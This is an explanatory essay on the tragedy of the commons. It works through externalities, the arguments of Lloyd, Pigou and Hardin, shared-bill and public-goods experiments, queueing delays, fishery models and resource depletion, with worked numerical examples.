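# How small costs from many agents add up to a large collective loss

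## What is a shared cost, and why do agents ignore most of it?

When many people use the same thing, each often gets the whole benefit of their own use but bears only part of the cost, and the other users bear the rest. The damage one person does may be too small to notice, but the combined damage can leave everyone worse off than if they had all used it less. People usually call this the tragedy of the commons and illustrate it with a pasture.

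Suppose ten herders graze cattle on a shared field that already holds about as many animals as it can feed well. One herder is considering buying another cow, which would earn him £100 a year after he has paid for its keep. The cow would also eat grass that the other cattle now eat, so all of them, including his own, would give less milk. Suppose this loss comes to £150 a year, split evenly so that each herder loses £15 (the figures are invented). The buyer would still be £85 better off, so the purchase makes sense for him. But the other nine herders would lose £135 between them, leaving the group as a whole £50 worse off.

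The other nine herders can do the same sum. If all ten buy a cow, each herder gains £100 from his own and loses £15 for each of the ten new cows, or £150 in total, so he ends the year £50 worse off.

In economics, an *agent* is anything that chooses between actions, such as a herder, a firm or a piece of software. The field is a *shared resource* because many agents use it, nobody can easily keep the others off it, and each agent's use reduces or degrades what is left for the others. Hot water in a shared house is also a shared resource, since someone who showers for half an hour leaves the next person with cold water.

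An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. Loud music at one in the morning, for example, disturbs the neighbours. The *private cost* of an action is the part the actor bears, the *external cost* is the part other people bear, and the *social cost* is the sum of the two. For the first herder's cow, these are £15, £135 and £150. A driver who joins the rush hour bears the private cost of her own fuel and time. She also adds a few seconds to the journey of every car behind her, an external cost that hardly any driver counts when deciding whether to take the car.

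The *marginal effect* of an act is the difference it makes, given what all the other agents do. The *aggregate effect* is the difference that all the acts make together, compared with nobody acting. If a thousand people a day cut across a lawn, together they wear a strip of it to mud, but one walker more or fewer makes no visible difference.

Last, an *equilibrium* is a situation in which no agent can do better for itself by changing only its own action. At a concert where everyone in front is standing, anyone who sits down sees nothing, so everyone stands, even though they see no better than if they had all stayed seated. The ten herders are in the same position if each has bought one extra cow and none can afford another. A herder who sold his extra cow would give up £100 to save himself £15. A situation can be an equilibrium without being good for the agents in it.

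The herder therefore counts his own £15 share of the damage but leaves out the other nine tenths. With a hundred herders on a larger field, he would leave out ninety-nine hundredths.

### Lloyd, Pigou and Hardin

The complaint that people overuse what they own in common is very old. Banner (2018), in *The Banality of the Commons*, traces it from Aristotle, who remarked that what belongs to the most people gets the least care, through two centuries of English writing on farming. Walter Blith, a writer on farm improvement, complained in 1652 that everyone put as many animals on the common as they could. Every four or five years, a rot among the sheep then wiped out whatever the overstockers had gained at their neighbours' expense. Blith valued one pasture at £300 as common land and an identical, fenced pasture next to it at nearly £1,000. His figures should be treated with some caution because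 he was arguing for enclosure, the conversion of common land into separate private plots.

William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, turned the complaint into an argument about incentives in two lectures he published in 1833. His main subject was population. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows faster than the food supply, and that people who can foresee the resulting misery still have children because they fail to control their passions. Lloyd thought that people with perfect control of their passions would do the same.

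Lloyd built up to this in steps, which Banner sets out. If two men work together and split the proceeds, each gets half of what his extra effort produces and bears half the loss if he slacks, so his motive to work is half what it would be alone. The motive shrinks as partners are added, until among a multitude each man's stake is "so small as to elude perception". Similarly, when two people share a purse, each spends a guinea as readily as he would spend half a guinea of his own. Lloyd then turned to cattle. A man who adds animals to his own fully stocked field takes the food from the animals he already has, but on a common most of it comes from other people's animals. Lloyd argued that a new child enters the labour market as a new calf enters the common, competing with everybody's children for a limited number of places.

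Lloyd wrote that people stock a common "to the point of saturation", past which one more animal no longer benefits its owner. The owner of a private field, who bears the full loss of the grass each added animal eats, stops at fewer animals.

Nearly a century later, the British economist Arthur Pigou described the gap between private and social results in general terms. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he compared an investment's "private net product", which is what it yields to the person who makes it, with its "social net product", which is what it yields to everyone. The two differ when A, while doing a paid service for B, incidentally helps or harms other people, and nobody has a practical way to charge those who gain or compensate those who lose. A lamp at the door of a private house also lights the street. Factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables and gives the whole town more washing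 to do. Motor cars wear out road surfaces. Banner notes that Pigou apparently never used the word "externality", but the smoke and the road wear are external costs in the sense given above.

Pigou also saw that A and B will not fix the problem themselves, because both are content with their bargain and the people it harms are not party to it. He looked to the state to tax activities whose harm to others goes uncharged and to subsidise those whose benefit to others goes unpaid. He considered the British petrol duty and motor licence, which paid for road upkeep, a very incomplete example of this. Economists now call a charge equal to the external cost a Pigouvian tax.

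Most people who know the argument know it from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 essay in *Science* by the biologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin asked what a herdsman gains by adding one animal to a shared pasture. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds when he sells the animal, so his gain is nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his loss is "only a fraction of –1". He therefore keeps adding animals, and so do the others, until the pasture is ruined.

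Taken literally, Hardin's numbers do not lead to ruin, because a gain of almost 1 and a total loss of 1 leave the group about where it started. For everyone to end up worse off, an extra animal must do clearly more total damage than its owner gains, such as £150 of damage for a £100 gain. That is plausible on a pasture already at its limit, which is the case Hardin had in mind, but it is an extra assumption that does not hold for every shared resource.

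Hardin was better on the importance of crowding. He applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people add something to the commons instead of taking something out. It hardly mattered how a lone frontiersman got rid of his waste, because the river cleaned itself before it reached anyone else. In a city the same habit is unbearable. Hardin concluded that the morality of an act depends on the state of the whole system at the time. One could add that private convenience was a decent guide to the common good on the frontier but became a bad one in the city. This somewhat resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise it hard.

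The pasture takes up only a few paragraphs of the essay, and Hardin used it to argue for coercive limits on population. He held that the welfare state had turned the cost of raising children into a shared cost, that appeals to conscience would fail, and that people had to give up the "freedom to breed". He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected. Later readers largely dropped this part. Banner recalls reading the essay as a law student in 1986 as a lesson in the merits of private property, with no discussion of population. Others have returned to the population argument to reject it, including researchers quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2019) who want to move past "Hardinesque population alarmism". A reader can accept the calculation about cattle without accepting the policy. Applying that calculation to children would require an estimate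 of what a birth costs other people, and Hardin gave none.

His picture of the commons is also disputed. Buck (1985) points out in *No Tragedy on the Commons* that the historical English common was open only to people who had inherited or received a right to use it. Simon Fairlie, in the magazine The Land (2009), cites the anthropologist Arthur McEvoy's account of farmers who met twice a year at the manor court to plan the coming months and penalise those who took more than their share. Fairlie adds that few farmers could have kept a large herd alive through the winter anyway. He is an open partisan of common land, but he concedes that overuse of badly regulated commons "certainly played a role at times".

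Hardin conceded in the 1990s that he should have called the essay "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons". Fairlie regards this as a retraction, and it does imply that sound management can prevent the tragedy. Field studies by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others have since described many communities that manage shared resources well. The incentive that Lloyd described still exists in such communities. Farmers who penalise a neighbour for overstocking presumably believe that he would otherwise be tempted to do it. But the historians' evidence undermines the claim that this temptation must lead to ruin, because people can see the temptation too and can talk to one another.

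### Ignorance, indifference and helplessness

"Ignoring" a shared cost can mean several things, and people who argue about the commons often mix up these meanings. Suppose three of the ten herders, Adam, Ben and Clara, each have a new cow on the overgrazed field. Adam doesn't know that his cow does any harm. He has noticed that his animals give less milk, but he blames the dry summer. Ben knows about the harm and doesn't care. Clara knows about it and wants the grass to recover, but she also knows that if she alone sells her cow, nine extra cows will still be there and the field will look much the same. She would give up £85 a year for an improvement that nobody would notice.

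Someone watching from the edge of the field could not tell the three apart. Lloyd made the same point about parents, writing that each can clearly foresee the consequences, "yet the conduct is the same as if that faculty had no existence". He concluded that overpopulation did not prove the people themselves imprudent, and that the fault might lie instead with "the constitution of the society" they belonged to.

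Each of the three would respond to a different change. Adam may well sell his cow if he sees the milk records. The records won't change what Ben or Clara does, because they have already read them. Clara will sell if the other nine make a believable promise to sell on condition that she does too. Ben would welcome such a promise from his neighbours, but if he could get away with it, he would keep his cow and enjoy the better grass. He will sell only if a fine, a fee or a rule that he cannot dodge changes what the cow is worth to him.

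People can easily mistake Clara for Ben and lecture her about responsibility. Hardin shrewdly described what someone in her position hears: that others will condemn her if she does not hold back, and, though nobody means to say it, that they will privately think her a simpleton if she stands aside while they carry on. He also claimed that appeals to conscience will eventually breed conscience out of the population. That claim is much weaker, because it holds only if restraint passes from parents to children strongly enough to outweigh everything else that shapes family size, and Hardin offered no measurements.

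Clara is right that she cannot rescue the field alone, but it is less clear that her cow therefore does no harm worth counting. Selling it would cost her £85 and save her neighbours £135 between them, though no single neighbour would gain more than £15.

None of the three set out to hurt anyone, and some acts with the same structure are plainly kind. In Pigou's pattern, A does B a real service, and the harm falls on people neither of them sees. An *AI agent*, a system built on a language model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, can easily be in A's position. It may do exactly what its user asked, and do it well, while adding a little to the load on a website that thousands of others need. The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* warns that making each AI system reliable is not enough, since agents that each act sensibly can together produce results none of them wants.

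## How can a cost of one unit to each person add up to a loss of ninety?

*Social Impact*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example in which a hundred people each choose whether to drive or walk. Driving gives the driver 10 units of utility (a score for how well off someone is) but does 100 units of damage to the air. Everyone breathes the same air, so each person, including the driver, loses 1 unit. Walking gives the walker 1 unit and harms nobody.

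A driver gets 10 units from driving and loses 1 to her own fumes, which leaves 9. Walking would give her 1, so she is 8 better off driving. Other people's fumes don't change this difference, because she breathes them either way. If thirty others drive, she gets 10 − 31 = −21 by driving and 1 − 30 = −29 by walking, which is still a difference of 8. The other ninety-nine people face the same choice, so they all drive. Each gets 10 from driving and loses 1 to each of the hundred cars, ending up with 10 − 100 = −90. If they had all walked, each would have ended up with 1.

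Each car costs each person 1 unit, however many cars there are. A hundred cars therefore cost each person 100 units, and her own decision controls only 1 of those units.

The textbook prints the total when everyone drives as 9000, or 90 for each person, but both figures should be negative. The drivers gain 1,000 between them and do 10,000 of damage, so the total is −9,000, or −90 for each person. Poole and Mackworth clearly mean this, since they then say that everyone would be much better off if no one drove.

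The table shows what happens between the two extremes.

| Number driving | Each driver gets | Each walker gets | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | −8 | −719 |
| 10 | 0 | −9 | −810 |
| 50 | −40 | −49 | −4,450 |
| 100 | −90 | – | −9,000 |

Each extra driver changes the total by 9 − 100 = −91, because she gains 9 by not walking and each of the hundred people loses 1. The first driver still does very well. With nine cars on the road, each driver gets 1, the same as if everyone had walked. With ten or more cars, drivers are worse off than that, but any one of them who went back to walking would lose another 8.

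The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let *b* be the *net private benefit* of an act, meaning what an agent gains by acting instead of taking its next best option, before subtracting its share of the social cost. For the driver, *b* is 10 − 1 = 9. Let *C* be the social cost of one act, shared equally by *n* people, including the actor. The actor bears *C*/*n*, so an agent that cares only about itself acts if *b* is greater than *C*/*n*. The act is good for the group only if *b* is greater than *C*.

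The trap occurs when *b* is more than *C*/*n* but less than *C*. For the drivers, *C*/*n* is 1, *b* is 9 and *C* is 100. For the ten herders and their extra cows, *C*/*n* is £15, *b* is £100 and *C* is £150.

*The Commons Dilemma Game* (Dawes, 1973) turned this structure into a game that psychologists could run with real players. In one version, each of ten players gets $20 for cooperating. A player who defects gets another $100, but each defection also brings a $120 penalty, split equally among all ten. The defector's share is $12, so defecting leaves her $88 better off whatever the others do. If all ten defect, they all get nothing. With only two players, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both confess than if they both keep quiet.

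The strength of the temptation is also a poor guide to the size of the group's loss. The temptation is *b* − *C*/*n*, and the group's loss from each act is *C* − *b*. In Dawes's game, the temptation is $88 and the loss is only $20. For the drivers, the temptation is 8 and the loss is 91, so a mild preference for driving does a lot of harm.

All of this assumes that the hundredth car does as much damage as the first, which is not true of many shared resources.

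### Six people and a restaurant bill

If six people split a restaurant bill equally, a dish that costs 30 shekels costs the person who orders it only 5. She gains by ordering it if she values it at more than 5 shekels (*C*/*n*), but the group as a whole gains only if she values it at more than 30 (*C*).

Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe (2004), in *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill*, tested this on groups of six at a restaurant near the Technion, an Israeli university. The diners were mostly strangers and wrote down their orders in silence. Those who paid for their own meals ordered 37.3 shekels' worth of food on average, those who split the bill ordered 50.9, and those who ate free ordered 82.3. Most of the extra food under bill-splitting was presumably worth ordering at a sixth of its price but not at full price. Splitting didn't make dinner cheaper on average, because the six still had to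 cover the whole bill.

People splitting a bill might order more because they pay less, or they might hold back a little out of concern for the others. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a fourth arrangement in which each diner paid a sixth of the cost of her own meal and the experimenters paid the rest. An extra dish then cost the diner the same as it would have under a split bill, but it cost the other diners nothing. These diners ordered 57.4 shekels' worth, slightly more than the 50.9 under a split bill. This would fit with people caring somewhat about each other's money, but with only twelve diners in the fourth arrangement, the difference could easily be chance.

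Beforehand, 80% of the diners the researchers asked said they would rather pay individually. They foresaw the problem, but diners who had to split the bill still ordered more. Friends who expect to eat together again might well show more restraint than strangers who don't talk to each other.

### Two ways for a group to grow

Whether a tragedy of the commons gets worse as the group grows depends on how the cost of each act changes.

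Sometimes the total cost of an act is fixed, and a larger group splits it more ways. A £30 dish adds £30 to the bill whether six or sixty people share it. In other cases each act costs every person a fixed amount, *c*. A message to a mailing list takes each reader ten seconds, however many other readers there are. If the list grows tenfold and the new members write as often as the old ones, ten times as many people each have ten times as many messages to read, so the total time spent reading rises a hundredfold.

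The table applies both kinds of growth to the drivers, with *b* at 9 throughout. The last column compares everyone driving with everyone walking.

| | People | Driver's share of her own damage | Burden on each person if all drive | Total burden if all drive | Each person's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each car does 100 of damage in total | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | −91 |
| | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | −91 |
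| | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | −91 |
| Each car costs every person 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | −1 |
| | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | −91 |
| | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | −991 |

When the total damage per car is fixed at 100, nobody in a group of ten drives, because each driver would bear 10 of her own damage to gain 9. Driving becomes worthwhile for each person once the group reaches twelve, when the driver's share falls to about 8.3. Adding more people makes that share harder to notice, but it doesn't increase the total damage each person bears. Each person bears a hundredth of the damage from a hundred cars, or a thousandth of the damage from a thousand cars, and both come to 100.

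When every person loses 1 unit for each car driven, the temptation to drive is the same in a group of any size, but the burden grows with the number of drivers. If all *n* people drive, each bears *n* times *c*, and the group bears *n* times *n* times *c*. Five people who all drive are better off than if they had all walked, since each gains 9 and loses 5. Nine people break even, because *b*/*c* is 9. In larger groups, everyone is worse off if all drive, and among a thousand people each has a net loss of 991. These numbers illustrate Hardin's point about the frontiersman and the city.

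Economists have tested both kinds of growth on real groups. In a typical experiment, a player can keep a token, worth one cent to her, or put it in a common pot that pays every member of the group a smaller sum, such as 0.3 cents. Keeping the token is like driving because it brings the player a cent and costs everyone in the group, including her, 0.3 cents. A purely selfish player would therefore keep every token, whatever the size of the group.

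Isaac and Walker compared groups of 4 and 10 in *Group size effects in public goods provision* (1988). The larger groups did worse when the payment to each member shrank as the group grew, which fits the idea that people respond to their own share. When the payment to each member stayed the same, group size made no clear difference.

Isaac, Walker and Williams then tested larger groups of 40 and 100, with 1,908 participants in all (*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, 1994). The large groups came closer to the best possible result than the small ones. But this advantage seems to depend on the payment. According to a later summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, the larger groups did better when each token paid every member 0.3 cents, but group size made no significant difference at 0.75 cents.

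One plausible reason is that giving does more good in a large group. A token that pays each member 0.3 cents is worth 1.2 cents in total to a group of four and 30 cents to a group of a hundred, but it costs the giver 0.7 cents in both. The stakes were low, and most of the players were students earning course credit, so these results may not apply to people whose living depends on the outcome. Still, they are a good reason not to treat the condition *C*/*n* as a forecast of what people will do, because it gives the point at which a selfish agent would act, and many people are not that selfish.

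### One decision on behalf of many people

So far each person has decided only for herself. Suppose instead that the people on one street vote on whether any of them will drive, and that they count the harm to every resident of the street. If *m* of the hundred people live there, each resident's car does them *m* units of harm in total. Five residents would still choose to drive, since each car brings a benefit of 9 and does them 5 units of harm. If *m* is more than 9, the residents are better off walking.

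This is true even if everyone else keeps driving. If the twenty people on one street walk and the other eighty people drive, each walker gets 1 − 80 = −79, which is a large loss but better than −90. The eighty drivers do better still, at −70, without giving anything up.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) used *k* for the smallest group that gains by holding back together when nobody else does. Among the hundred drivers, *k* is 10. He pointed out that *k* can change with population size in different ways, and the two kinds of growth are an example. If each car costs every person 1 unit, ten people are enough in a population of any size. If each car does a fixed 100 units of damage in total, the group must contain more than 9% of the population, which means 91 people out of a thousand.

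*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) gives a simple model of how countries price carbon dioxide emissions. A country acting alone counts only the climate damage it suffers itself, so it sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions multiplied by its own share of the world economy. With ten equal countries, each would charge 10% of the price that would be best for the world. Real countries differ in size, and the large ones both count more of the damage and emit more, which raises the average to about 12%.

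An agent that bears only a small share of a very large harm may still gain by reducing it alone. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, estimate that a ton of carbon dioxide does $1,367 of damage worldwide, of which $226 falls on the United States and $216 on the European Union, about a sixth each. Many emission cuts cost less per ton than these amounts, so Bilal and Känzig calculate that the United States would gain by decarbonising 86% of its economy even if no one else acted, and the European Union 84%. Smaller economies might not gain by acting alone.

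These figures depend heavily on the damage estimate, which is much higher than conventional ones and, as Bilal and Känzig acknowledge, quite uncertain. With conventional estimates of $22 for the United States and $28 for the European Union, either one acting alone would have reason to decarbonise only about 30% of its economy. Most of that decarbonisation would pay for itself even if climate change did no damage.

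Governments do not seem to follow the formula. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* that if countries counted only their own damage, carbon prices would rise in proportion to population. The United States, with roughly thirty times Sweden's population, should then have a carbon price about thirty times as high, other things being equal. The researchers looked for such a pattern in 2020 carbon prices, allowing for differences in income, expected climate damage and other factors, and did not find one. They suggest that lobbying, fear of losing business to foreign competitors and weak public support may explain lax climate policy better than free-riding does.

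One year of prices cannot rule out a modest effect of size. But the result casts doubt on an assumption in the walking street example, that whoever decides for many people also counts the harm to all of them. A government that listens mainly to its coal industry may control the emissions of 300 million people and still count very little of the harm to them.

Concentrated control also fails when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a delivery company owns all hundred cars, and the wind carries their fumes into the next valley. The company controls every car but bears none of the damage, so it has no more reason to limit its driving than a single driver would. Putting more acts under one decision-maker helps only if more of the victims come under it too. This is the main difficulty for most countries because, as Nordhaus notes, most of the damage from a country's emissions happens elsewhere.

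A group that learns to restrain itself can even make outsiders worse off. Schelling mentions racketeers who enforce a code of silence and conspirators who organise a monopoly. Rival sellers each gain by undercutting the others, but if they all do it, their profits disappear. The sellers have the same problem as the drivers, and they can solve it by agreeing to keep prices up, but then their customers pay more.

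### When a large total cost is worth paying

If *b* is greater than *C*, the damage still adds up, but there is no trap. Suppose the hundred people need to reach a hospital that is too far to walk to, so driving is worth 150 more to each of them than staying at home. If they all drive, the damage is 10,000 in total and 100 each, as before, but each person gains 150 and so ends up 50 better off. Air measurements alone would not distinguish this town from the one where everybody drove for a benefit of 9. To judge whether people are doing too much of something, one has to know how much they benefit from it as well as the total damage.

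The problem is harder when people differ. Suppose ten of the hundred need the hospital and the other ninety would merely prefer not to walk. The total is highest if the ten drive and the ninety walk, and Poole and Mackworth's proposed tax of 99 per driver would bring this about. Compared with a day on which nobody drives, the ten patients each gain 150 and lose 10 to the fumes, while the ninety walkers each lose 10. The total rises by 500, but nine people in ten are worse off. When *b* is greater than *C*, the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, but a higher total doesn't guarantee that they will.

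## What happens when damage grows faster than use?

In the examples so far, every extra car or cow does as much damage as the one before. In practice, a car delays almost nobody on an empty motorway but many people in the rush hour, so the social cost of an act, *C*, depends on how heavily everyone else is already using the resource.

### Queues

Suppose a computer can process an average of 100 jobs a second, one at a time and in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random, *x* of them a second on average, and some take longer than others. In the standard model of a queue with one server, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is 1/(100 − *x*) seconds. Increasing the load by 10%, from 90 jobs a second to 99, makes the average time ten times as long, from a tenth of a second to one second.

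If *x* jobs arrive each second and each takes 1/(100 − *x*) seconds, their delays add up to *x*/(100 − *x*). This total rises with *x* at a rate of 100/(100 − *x*)², which is the marginal delay, or the delay one more job adds across all jobs. At a load of 90, the marginal delay is 100/10², or 1 second, of which 0.1 falls on the job itself and 0.9 on the other jobs. At a load of 99, it is 100/1², or 100 seconds, of which 1 falls on the job itself and 99 on the others.

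| Load (jobs a second) | Job's own delay (seconds) | Delay it adds to others (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |

A job that needs a hundredth of a second of processing can delay other people's jobs by a total of a minute and a half. A job that arrives at a load of 99 has about one second of work ahead of it. New work arrives 99% as fast as the computer can do it, so the queue takes about 100 seconds to clear. Nearly 10,000 jobs arrive in that time, and each finishes about a hundredth of a second later than it otherwise would, a delay too short for anyone to notice.

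The share of the damage that falls on the job causing it also depends on the load. At a load of 99, that share is a hundredth, as it is for a driver in a town of a hundred people, but at a load of 50 it is half. The number of people using the computer doesn't affect this share, as long as each person sends only a small part of the jobs.

Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, quote a formula from earlier work by Haviv and Ritov for the average waiting time that a job adds to others. It gives the same 0.9 and 99 seconds for jobs of typical, varying lengths. Under this formula, long jobs do disproportionate harm. At a load of 90, a job that takes a hundredth of a second adds about 0.86 seconds to other people's delays. A one-second job is a hundred times as long but adds about 530 seconds, some 620 times as much.

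Now suppose that plenty of people have jobs to send, and that each thinks a result is worth waiting up to one second for. While the average delay is under a second, somebody can gain by sending another job. The load therefore rises to 99, where the delay is one second and nobody gains anything from having the computer. The best load for the group is 90, the point at which one more job would add one second to all the users' combined waiting time. Each of those 90 jobs is worth a second and takes a tenth of one, so the users gain the equivalent of 81 seconds for every second the computer runs. Sending 9 fewer jobs out of every 99 would take them from no benefit to the most the computer can give them.

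These are long-run averages. A queue that starts empty takes minutes to build up at a load of 99, so a short rush does less harm than the formula implies. Many real servers also turn requests away when the queue gets too long, so some of the damage is failed requests instead of slow ones.

### A fishery that earns nothing

In 1951 a Canadian government board sent a young economist, H. Scott Gordon, to study the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) reports that he found too many poor fishermen competing for the same lobsters. In several fisheries, particularly lobster, the numbers of fishermen and traps had grown substantially, but the catch had not risen for years.

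Gordon explained that a fisherman deciding whether to join a fishery looks at what the average boat earns. But his boat adds less than that to the fishery's total earnings, because the other boats would have caught some of the fish he takes. New boats keep arriving until the average boat only just covers its costs. This is why, Gordon (1954) wrote in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, the natural resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". Rent is the income left over after paying for boats, fuel and labour.

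Later economists turned this into a game with a fixed number of players. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) gives a version in which each player decides how much of the resource to take, and the return on each unit falls by a fixed amount with every extra unit taken. Suppose each boat on a fishing ground earns £330 a day after costs, minus £1 for every boat on the ground. With 100 boats, each earns £230.

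Suppose ten owners have 30 boats each, and each of the 300 boats earns £30 a day, so each owner makes £900. If one owner sends out a 31st boat, it earns £29, but his other 30 boats each earn £1 less, so he ends up £1 worse off. He also ends up £1 worse off if he keeps a boat at home. The same is true for all ten owners, so this is an equilibrium. But each owner's 30th boat adds only £1 a day to his own income and costs the other nine owners £270.

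For the general case, let *T* be the total number of boats, so that each earns 330 − *T* pounds. An owner with *s* boats who adds another gains about 330 − *T* from it and loses £1 on each of his *s* boats, so he stops when *s* = 330 − *T*. If *n* owners all do this, then *T* = *ns*, which gives *s* = 330/(*n* + 1). Each boat also earns 330/(*n* + 1) pounds, so the owners together earn *n* × 330²/(*n* + 1)². The most they could earn is 330²/4, which is what a single owner would earn, so they keep 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the best possible surplus.

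| Owners | Boats each | Total boats | Earnings per boat | Total earnings | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 165 | £165 | £27,225 | 100% |
| 2 | 110 | 220 | £110 | £24,200 | 89% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | £30 | £9,000 | 33% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 327 | £3.27 | £1,068 | 4% |

(An owner with 3.3 boats sends out three every day and a fourth on some days.)

Two owners do nearly as well as one, because each still bears half the damage. Most of the loss comes as the number of owners rises from two to ten, and by then most of the boats are already there. Going from 10 owners to 100 adds only 27 boats to the 300, but it eliminates almost nine tenths of what the ten were earning. As with the last few jobs in the queue, a small increase in use when the ground is nearly full removes most of the remaining profit on every boat.

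These figures assume a fixed number of owners. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016) note in *Harvesting the Commons* that if anyone can join for a fee, the total surplus shrinks towards zero as the fee does.

The straight line is only a simplifying assumption. Gros (2022), in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, proves for a broad class of models that the typical user's payoff falls with the square of the number of users. When the number of users doubles, each gets about a quarter as much, because more people are sharing a smaller total. In his simulations, the effect becomes important with as few as ten or twenty users.

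Gros also finds an exception for users whose costs are much lower than everyone else's, whom he calls oligarchs. They can keep a large profit however many others join, because the others stop expanding when their own margins vanish, which still leaves a margin for anyone with lower costs. Average income on a commons can therefore be low while a few people do very well and have little reason to support a limit. The result also fails when users have strong economies of scale, because newcomers may not be able to enter.

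In laboratory games of this kind, people have behaved roughly as the formula predicts. *Appropriating the Commons* (2002), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that the selfish equilibrium best describes players' total use in the basic version, where they cannot talk to or punish one another. This result is gloomier than that of the token experiments, in which many players gave something away. But it concerns only totals, so some players may have held back while others took more than their share.

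### A resource that grows back

In Gordon's fishery, boats get in each other's way, but the fishery is still there the next day. Too large a catch this year also leaves fewer fish to breed next year. Parent and colleagues credit the biologist Milner Schaefer, rather than Gordon, with properly building this into the model.

The usual assumption is *logistic growth*, in which a small stock grows at a steady percentage rate and growth slows to zero as the stock approaches the most that the water can support. Suppose the water can support 100 units of fish and a small stock grows by 40% a round. A stock of *X* then grows by 0.4 × *X* × (1 − *X*/100) each round. The stock grows by only 3.6 units when it is at 10, because there are few fish to breed, and by the same amount at 90, because there is little room or food left. It grows fastest at 50, adding 10 units a round, which is the *maximum sustainable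 yield*, the most that people can take each round indefinitely.

If ten users start with a full stock and each take 1 unit a round, the stock gradually falls towards 50 and levels off, so they can continue indefinitely. If they each take 1.1 units, they remove 11 units a round, which is more than the stock can replace at any size.

| After round | Stock if the ten take 1.1 each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
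| 10 | 60 |
| 20 | 49 |
| 30 | 37 |
| 35 | 26 |
| 39 | 7 |
| 40 | 0 |

In the fortieth round, there are not enough fish left for everyone. By then, each user has caught about 4 units more than if they had all taken 1 unit per round, but after that they catch nothing. Within five more rounds, restrained users would have caught more in total.

The decline is also easy to misread. The stock falls by only about 1 unit a round between rounds 12 and 26, so a user who saw only those rounds might think the fishery had nearly stabilized. But once the stock is below 50, every fish caught also reduces the next round's growth, and the last 37 units disappear in ten rounds.

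A single user can cause this. If nine users take 1 unit each and the tenth takes 1.1, the total is 10.1, and the stock still runs out after about 150 rounds. Whether the extra tenth of a unit does lasting harm depends almost entirely on how much the other nine take. If they took 0.9 units each, it would do no lasting harm.

Taking exactly the maximum is risky too. Suppose the stock has settled at 50 and a disease kills 5 units of fish. The stock now grows by 9.9 a round while the users take 10 in total, so it keeps shrinking, its growth slows further, and it eventually collapses. If the users gave up a tenth of their catch and took 0.9 each, the stock would settle at about 66 and could recover from any accident that left more than about 34.

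### When patience helps

One possible reason people destroy a fishery they hope to use next year is that they don't care much about next year. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that even a group acting together would do best to use up a stock if the group discounted the future faster than a small stock can grow, which here means by more than 40% a round. If the group discounted the future by only 10% a round and fish were cheap to catch, it would run the stock down to 37.5 units and then take about 9.4 units a round indefinitely. A stock below the level of maximum yield therefore doesn't prove that anyone has behaved selfishly.

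When users act separately, each also has to consider who will get the fish he leaves behind. A unit left in a small stock becomes 1.4 units next round. A sole owner gets all 1.4, but a user who shares the stock equally with nine others gets only 0.14. It then makes sense for him to take the unit now, even if he cares about the next round as much as this one.

He may still hold back if he expects the others to respond. Suppose the ten are taking 1 unit each from a stock of 50, and everyone knows that if anybody takes more, the others will take whatever is left. A cheat can take 10 units before that happens, but then the fishery is gone. Someone who values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before it values 1 unit a round for ever at 1 + *d* + *d*² + ..., or 1/(1 − *d*). This is more than 10 if *d* is above 0.9. A user who discounts the future by 5% a round will therefore keep taking 1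 unit, and one who discounts it by 20% will take the 10. Joosten (2011), in *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion about fishermen who choose between a harmless method and one that catches more now and less later. If they are patient enough, self-interest can save the stock.

Threats of this sort seem to require users to remember who cheated, but economists have also studied games in which users respond only to how much is left. Levhari and Mirman introduced the best-known version in 1980. In their example, two users run the stock down further than they would if they cooperated, but they don't wipe it out. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (1993), Dutta and Sundaram analysed games of this type more generally and found that users need not overexploit the resource. They even give an example in which users take too little.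 This could happen if, say, each user expected the others to start grabbing once the stock fell below a certain level, so all of them kept it well above that level. Dutta and Sundaram found no equilibrium as good for the users as the best joint plan, so self-interested users always lose something, even if they don't exhaust the resource.

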